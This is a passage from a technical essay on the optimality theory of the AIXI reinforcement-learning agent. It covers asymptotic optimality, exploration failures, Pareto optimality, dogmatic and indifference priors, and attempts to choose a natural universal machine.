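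The 2002 premise also doesn't match the proof. The premise requires convergence in each $\nu$ with probability one under $\nu$, while the proof uses convergence under $\mu$. This is fairly easy to repair if the same policy picks the actions. For each $\nu$, the histories on which convergence fails have probability zero under $\nu$. If such histories occur under $\mu$, the posterior weight of $\nu$ goes to zero along them, and its shortfall stops mattering. No similar repair is available when the agent never takes the informative actions.

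### AIXI stops exploring

No policy is self-optimizing over all computable environments, so Lattimore and Hutter study a weaker goal. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, its shortfall goes to zero with probability one along the histories the policy itself produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of the shortfall does so, which allows infinitely many serious mistakes as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. Hutter had conjectured in his book on universal artificial intelligence that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010.

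*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of what goes wrong. A safe action always gives reward 0.5. A risky action gives reward 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. At step 0, trying the risky action once has a value of about 0.59, so the agent should explore. If it tries the action at step 100 or later and gets 0, the probability that the action will always give 0 rises to at least 102/103. Another attempt then has a value of at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the risky action starts giving reward 1 after that, the agent still receives 0.5 per step forever instead of 1.

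Orseau's theorem applies to every Bayes-mixture policy whose class includes all computable environments, whatever the positive weights. In Leike's version of the proof, the environment $\mu$ has a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 and an exploratory action that leads to a long run of zero rewards. A run that begins at time $t$ lasts until at most a fraction $1/t$ of the discounted weight remains, and the agent then returns to where it started.

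Suppose the mixture agent explored infinitely often in $\mu$. At the start of each excursion its true value would be at most $1/t$, which goes to zero. An agent's predictions converge to the truth along its own history, so the value it expects, $V_\xi^*$, would also go to zero at those times. But $\mu$ is deterministic, so its weight never falls below $w_\mu$, and the safe action always earns 1/2 in $\mu$. Therefore $V_\xi^*$ is always at least $w_\mu/2$, which is a contradiction. So there is some step $t_0$ from which the agent never explores again.

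Another environment, $\nu$, behaves like $\mu$ until $t_0$, after which the exploratory action leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same history in $\nu$ as in $\mu$, so it never discovers this reward. It stays 1/2 below the optimum at every later step, so its average shortfall also converges to 1/2. AIXI is therefore neither strongly nor weakly asymptotically optimal, and choosing a better universal prior can't fix this.

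### What no deterministic policy can do

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments, provided that a program can compute the discount. In their proof, action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and action "down" gives 0. A stretch of steps is long if it carries more than a quarter of the remaining discounted weight. Whenever a policy begins a long stretch of "down", its value is at most 3/8. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can therefore begin only finitely many such stretches, so there is a time $T$ after which it begins none.

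The second environment is identical to the first until $T$. After that, "down" gives a reward of 0 until the agent has taken it for a whole long stretch, and then gives 1 forever. The policy never completes such a stretch, so it receives the same rewards as in the first environment, at most 1/2 in total. Switching to "down" for good would earn at least 3/4, because the wait takes up only a quarter of the weight. The shortfall is therefore always at least 1/4.

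Weak optimality is harder to rule out, and whether it is possible depends on the discount. No deterministic policy is even weakly optimal under $\gamma_k = \frac{1}{k(k+1)}$. With this discount, the remaining weight at step $t$ is exactly $1/t$, so half of it lies between steps $t$ and $2t$. An agent of age $t$ may then need about $t$ more steps to find out whether an unfamiliar course of action is worthwhile. Lattimore and Hutter make "down" slightly worse than "up" and show that each such exploration lowers the running average by a fixed amount. A weakly optimal policy can therefore explore only finitely many times, so it fails in an environment where reaching a large reward requires exploring again later.

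This discount satisfies Hutter's condition for the ergodic case, since $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k = k/(k+2) \to 1$. In ergodic environments, a fixed amount of exploration is enough for any given accuracy, so exploration takes up a smaller share of the horizon as the horizon grows. In general environments, a longer horizon also requires longer exploration. Leike discusses a discount between the two extremes, $\gamma_k = e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, whose horizon grows without limit but more slowly than the agent's age.

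Lattimore and Hutter also show that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal under any discount. An environment can run the policy's program to predict its next action and give a reward of 1 only for other actions, so the policy gets no reward even though a reward of 1 is always available.

### Adding exploration

Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting and deterministic computable environments by adding random exploration. The agent otherwise acts as though the first environment on its list that fits the history were the true one. At step $n$ it has probability $1/n$ of starting a burst of about $\log n$ random actions. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so with probability one the agent tries every course of action that matters. They also take up a vanishing share of its time, so they don't prevent weak optimality.

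The proof for deterministic policies does not apply to randomized ones, because a randomized policy can explore less and less often without ever stopping. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ still explores infinitely often, since the sum of $1/t$ diverges. So there is no fixed time $T$ after which a hidden reward cannot be discovered.

Later agents try to explore more intelligently. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced with Hutter in 2013, measures how much it expects to learn from exploring by the expected change in its posterior weights. When this exceeds a slowly falling threshold, the agent explores for an entire effective horizon. Otherwise it follows the Bayes-mixture policy. BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

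Thompson sampling is simpler. The agent draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and draws again. If rewards are lower than the sampled environment predicts, that is evidence against it. The true environment's weight doesn't vanish, so the agent keeps getting chances to follow the optimal policy. Leike proves that the expected shortfall goes to zero in every countable class under any discount, a property he calls asymptotic optimality in mean. This allows infinitely many bad decisions as long as their probability goes to zero. He also gives an example where Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal.

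More exploration can reduce reward in the meantime. Leike describes a choice among $n+1$ levers, where the first gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown lever gives 1, and the rest give 0. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, the Bayes-mixture policy always pulls the first lever and loses 1 unit of reward in total compared with always pulling the best one. Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and loses about 500.

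Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, finally achieved strong optimality for all computable environments, including random ones. Their agent, Inq, considers expeditions of every length $m$, each designed to teach it as much as possible. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to take the expedition's next action. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of exploring goes to zero. Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, since getting locked into long ones would make its value drop infinitely often. The proof needs a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting, which is the opposite of Hutter's condition for ergodic environments. (Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike proves optimality in mean and leaves the weak version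 open.)

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Instead of planning ahead as AIXI does, Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions and picks the best next action given those predictions. It inherits the self-optimizing property under the extra assumption that the policy it predicts for itself eventually does at least as well in the mixture $\xi$ as the comparison policies, up to an error that vanishes. Catt and colleagues had not yet found an interesting class where this assumption and the theorem's other conditions all hold.

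Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, go further with AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. It predicts the total discounted reward that would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI can be configured so that, with probability one, its shortfall eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$. This is weaker than strong optimality because AIQI keeps choosing actions at random at a constant nonzero rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem allows at most one random choice per thousand steps on average.

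The result also assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards that its own behavior produces, which is demanding because that behavior depends on the hypotheses. The assumption can be met with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Kim and Lee also show that AIQI isn't self-optimizing in general. When it learns from another policy's history, it learns what actions are worth if that policy continues, and these values can be misleading once AIQI takes over. Their method does help Self-AIXI. When Self-AIXI takes random actions at a constant rate, it reaches the same kind of near-optimality without the earlier assumptions.

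### Optimal inside a trap

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its current situation, however it got there. In the heaven and hell example, no action makes any difference after the first step, so the shortfall from then on is zero. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal, including the one that enters hell on the first step.

Leike shows that if an agent is optimal in mean, the average reward it has lost per step since the beginning goes to zero, provided that the environment is recoverable, the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, and the discount weights are positive and decreasing. An environment is recoverable if an agent that switches to the optimal policy late ends up with nearly the same future value as one that followed it from the start. Without recoverability, the average loss can stay large.

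Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that trying to be asymptotically optimal can be dangerous. If the true environment never offers a value approaching the maximum, a strongly optimal agent must try every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If it tried some plan only $n$ times, some computable environment would look the same until attempt $n+1$ and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it wouldn't be strongly optimal.

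One of those plans might destroy the agent. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. With probability one, the agent is therefore either destroyed or incapacitated, which is Cohen and colleagues' term for no longer being able to cause its own destruction. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents when the opportunities for destruction recur often enough. AIXI avoids this outcome in some environments because it may stop exploring, which they consider reasonable given the danger.

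An alternative agent, called Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. If the horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. But Mentee is not guaranteed to approach the best possible value, and its safety while exploring depends on the mentor's judgment.

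## 2015 to 2026: every policy is Pareto-optimal, and the prior decides the rest

AIXI is neither self-optimizing nor asymptotically optimal over all computable environments. Hutter's two Pareto theorems do cover it, because they hold for every class of environments and all positive weights. But in 2015 Leike and Hutter found that every policy is Pareto-optimal in AIXI's class, and that which policies are balanced Pareto-optimal depends on the choice of prior.

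### An environment to defend any policy

Suppose some policy $\pi$ is not Pareto-optimal over all computable environments. Then a rival policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some environment $\rho$. Let $h$ be the first history where the two policies choose different actions and the rival has the higher value in $\rho$ from then on, and let $k$ be the step at which they choose those actions.

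Now build an environment $\mu$ that produces the percepts in $h$ whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step $k$ is $\pi(h)$, $\mu$ gives reward 1 forever. After any other action it gives reward 0 forever. The two policies earn the same rewards before step $k$, and then $\pi$ earns everything that remains while the rival earns nothing. The difference in discounted reward is

$$\sum_{i\ge k}\gamma_i = \Gamma_k > 0.$$

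If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the two policies first differ at step 11, the rival loses about 35% of the total discounted reward. This contradicts the assumption that the rival does at least as well in every environment.

A program for $\mu$ only has to store one finite history and one action, so it exists even if no program can compute $\pi$. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", and the class of all computable environments contains one for every policy and every point where another policy could diverge from it. In the heaven and hell example, a third action that led to hell in both environments made a policy fail the Pareto test. If we add a third environment where that action leads to heaven and the others lead to hell, the policy passes.

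Restricting the class of environments doesn't do much to avoid this result. The environment $\mu$ needs only a counter up to $k$ and two final states, so the result already holds for finite-state partially observable Markov decision processes, where percepts may not reveal the full state.

The 2002 theorem is still true. No policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment in the class and better in at least one. But the same is true of an agent that repeats one action forever, and of an agent designed to minimize its reward. The new proof doesn't use the prior weights, so Pareto optimality in this class doesn't depend on whether an agent learns or favors simple environments.

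### Balanced Pareto optimality as an intelligence score

Balanced Pareto optimality does exclude policies, because it requires the highest prior-weighted sum of values. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this sum as a measure of intelligence, by which they meant an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu\in M} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi.$$

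Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted value from the first step. A policy is balanced Pareto-optimal exactly when it has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. AIXI has the highest score by definition if the agent and the score use the same prior. A policy that minimizes expected reward in $\xi$ has the lowest score.

Results on prediction suggest that changing the prior can change the score only a little. Switching to another universal Turing machine changes every $K(\nu)$ by at most some constant $c$, roughly the length of a program that translates between the machines. This adds at most $c\ln 2$ to the bound on a predictor's total squared error, or about 5 if $c$ is 7 bits. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the result to predictors that only approximate the mixture. Their average guarantee keeps the same form, with constants that depend only on the pair of machines.

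Seven bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 128. This factor adds only its logarithm to a predictor's total lifetime loss, but it can change an agent's first choice, which may be irreversible.

A universal prior can put almost all its weight on any computable environment. If $\xi$ is a universal mixture and $\rho$ is computable, then $0.001\,\xi + 0.999\,\rho$ is also a universal mixture, because every environment keeps a positive weight. Suppose AIXI, with any prior, takes $a$ as its first action. Let $\rho$ give reward 0 forever to any agent that starts with $a$ and reward 1 forever to every other agent. Under the new mixture, this AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

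### The dogmatic prior

That example leaves the agent alone and rigs the score. Leike and Hutter also rig the agent, so that it follows any computable policy $\pi$ we choose. They start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and build an environment $\nu$ in two parts. As long as the agent's actions agree with $\pi$, $\nu$ produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$. From the first disagreement on, it produces an empty observation and reward 0 forever. The new mixture is

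$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

(The weights may add up to less than 1.) This is the dogmatic prior.

$\nu$ and $\xi$ give the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows $\pi$, so the posterior weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell, no matter how long it follows $\pi$.

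If the agent keeps following $\pi$ after history $h$, it expects a value of $V_\xi^\pi(h)$. If it disobeys, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, for an expected value of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

So whenever $V_\xi^\pi(h) > \varepsilon$, the action $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent can deviate from $\pi$ only if it expects following $\pi$ to earn at most 1% of the maximum possible reward.

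If the agent disobeyed once and received any percept other than the empty one, it would rule out $\nu$ for good. It never tries this because the test looks too dangerous. The mimicry is essential because $\nu$ would lose weight while the agent obeyed if it predicted the wrong rewards for obedience. A comment on the forum post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* illustrates this with an AIXI that keeps printing "I am stupid", because its hell environment returns just what an ordinary universal prior would predict.

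Leike and Hutter apply the dogmatic prior to sequence prediction, where the agent gets reward 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gets every third bit right. If the sequence is all ones, for example, $\pi$ could guess 1, 0, 0 over and over. Its average reward of 1/3 is far above a small $\varepsilon$, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior follows $\pi$. Out of 300 bits, AIXI gets 100 right, while an agent that guesses at random gets about 150.

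This failure occurs only if the agent looks beyond the next reward. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it succeeds at sequence prediction, as Hutter had shown. When $\pi$ is about to guess wrong, such an agent expects almost no reward from following $\pi$, so the threat of hell does not stop it from deviating.

A dogmatic prior can also keep an agent on any lever of a bandit problem that gives an average reward above $\varepsilon$, or in any loop of a Markov decision process that meets the same condition. For example, an agent might forever pull a lever that gives 0.02 when another gives 1. Orseau had to design special environments to make AIXI fail, but with a dogmatic prior it can fail at the simplest tasks in the field.

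### How far a change of prior can go

For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI's value from the first step nearly equal to that policy's value in every environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the steps after the first 44 carry less than 1% of the discounted weight, so AIXI only has to copy the policy for 44 steps. Because there are finitely many histories of that length, Leike and Hutter can choose $\varepsilon$ smaller than the policy's expected value after every one of them. The dogmatic prior then makes AIXI follow the policy for all 44 steps.

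This has consequences for the Legg–Hutter score in both directions:

- Fix any prior for the score. Some computable policy comes arbitrarily close to the minimum, since it can store the worst actions for the first 44 steps (or however many matter) in a table. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for that policy then scores close to the minimum too.
- Fix any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Under its own dogmatic prior, AIXI behaves almost exactly like it, and AIXI's score is the maximum. So doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

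If the agent's lifetime is finite, the policy doesn't have to be computable, because a table can hold all its actions. Every policy is then the unique AIXI policy for some universal prior, on the histories that policy can produce.

If the agent's lifetime is limited to $m$ steps, there is also a prior under which all policies are equally good, which Leike and Hutter call the indifference prior. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. They define a universal machine that uses the first $m$ bits of each program to decide when to swap the agent's actions. If bit $t$ is 1, the machine swaps the action at step $t$ before passing it to the rest of the program. All settings of these $m$ bits have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the rest of the program is equally likely to receive 0 or 1. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends entirely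 on how it breaks ties.

This machine is odd, since it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result fails if we extend the lifetime without changing the machine. Prediction has a similar problem, because if every program is longer than $m$ bits, a bound of $K$ errors allows all of the first $m$ predictions to be wrong.

These problems do not arise in Hutter's class of ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon. No environment in that class can trap the agent in a hell, so the Bayes-mixture policy becomes optimal for any positive prior weights.

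### The search for a natural machine

One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. The theorems show that bad universal machines exist, but not that a machine based on an ordinary programming language is one of them. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but we need a definition of "natural" to exclude unnatural machines in general.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to find a natural universal computer. He starts with an ordinary universal computer and a string of a million random bits. Given random input, this computer outputs the string with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. He then defines a bad computer that prints the string if its input starts with 0 and runs the ordinary computer on the rest of the input if it starts with 1. The bad computer is just as universal, but it prints the string about half the time on random input.

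The bad computer can emulate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to emulate the bad one. Müller's idea was that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. After reading one bit of input, a universal computer behaves like a possibly different computer, so feeding in random bits produces a random walk from computer to computer. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each computer in the long run, those shares would be natural weights.

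Müller shows that the shares don't exist by constructing an endless chain of universal computers in which the $i$-th leads to the next with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$. A walk that enters at the start of the chain has at least a 28% chance of never coming back, and the long-run share of every computer is zero.

He also gives a more general reason for pessimism. Renaming all of a computer's outputs by some computable rule, such as swapping zeros and ones, should not change how natural the computer is. There are infinitely many such renamings, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to 1. Some smaller sets of computers do have well-defined shares, but renaming the outputs gives another set that is just as natural. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into this ambiguity.

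A more modest proposal is to fix a reference machine $U$ and accept only machines that have short translation programs to and from it. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on these lengths for their own bad machines (the middle column leaves out a constant):

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on $U$ | Bits to run $U$ on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime $m$ | $K(U) + K(m)$ | $m$ |
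| Dogmatic, policy $\pi$ | $K(U) + K(\pi) + K(\varepsilon)$ | $-\log_2\varepsilon$, rounded up |

The proposal would work against the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since the bound for a million steps is a million bits. It does much less against the dogmatic prior, because running $U$ on the dogmatic machine takes only 7 bits if $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$, which makes the agent follow $\pi$ much more strictly, raises this to 20 bits. Running the dogmatic machine on $U$ also takes few bits if $\pi$ is a simple policy such as "always take action 0". Any limit loose enough to allow ordinary differences between programming languages would probably allow these machines too. Someone would also still have to choose $U$.

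Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies this for prediction and proves that averages of universal priors, with a positive weight on each, form exactly the same class as the universal priors themselves. Averaging therefore produces another universal prior. Young considers this a partial answer to the search for natural machines, because any subclass with better properties must restrict the weights in some way. His predictor can adjust its weights on the machines as data come in, but a dogmatic agent never receives the relevant data.

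*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one reference machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. People could still write programs in their favorite languages and translate them for that machine. A shared machine would make the constants in prediction theorems comparable, but an agent built on it might still explore too little.

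*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This works well for prediction, and AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own actions under any universal prior. But only one of the 2002 optimality theorems, Pareto optimality, gives AIXI the same guarantee for every machine, and every other policy is Pareto-optimal too.

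### AIXI as a relative theory

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI has no optimality property left that is both nontrivial and independent of a subjective choice. They called AIXI a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the universal machine, but thought it might still serve as a gold standard for AI. They blamed the problem on discounting, which makes an agent start exploiting what it knows before it has learned much beyond its prior.

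One could accept all this and still deny that it is a defect. Any universal prior makes assumptions, since what counts as simple depends on the language. Refusing a test that looks fatal is also often sensible. A person who has heard that a cable is live shouldn't touch it to find out, and the dogmatic agent reasons the same way from a worse prior. Its mistake is also easy to correct from outside. If someone else takes over for one step, disobeys $\pi$ and gets an ordinary percept, that percept rules out $\nu$ and leaves the agent with the ordinary mixture $\xi$.

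This is a reasonable defense of AIXI as a model for research. It gives less support to Hutter's original claim of optimality, because it requires someone to get the prior right. Correcting the agent from outside also requires someone who knows that the disobedient action is safe.

Recent papers by Hutter and his colleagues still cite the 2002 results, with varying qualifications. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls AIXI Pareto-optimal and self-optimizing. It then describes the dogmatic prior, notes that a suitable choice of universal machine produces it, and recommends adding exploration such as Thompson sampling. The passage doesn't mention that every policy is Pareto-optimal in AIXI's class. It also attributes AIXI's failure to become optimal to the possibility of a bad prior, which understates the problem because Orseau's theorem covers every universal prior.

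*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, relies on the prior-weighted average instead, so its case for AIXI depends on the prior. It argues that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. Those principles favor short programs, but they don't specify which machine to use when measuring program length, and a dogmatic prior also satisfies them.

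The same report says that AIXI handles exploration automatically and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. A dogmatic agent also stops when it is certain enough, but its certainty comes from the prior. The report acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on that data. This could counter a dogmatic prior if the data show what happens to agents that disobey.
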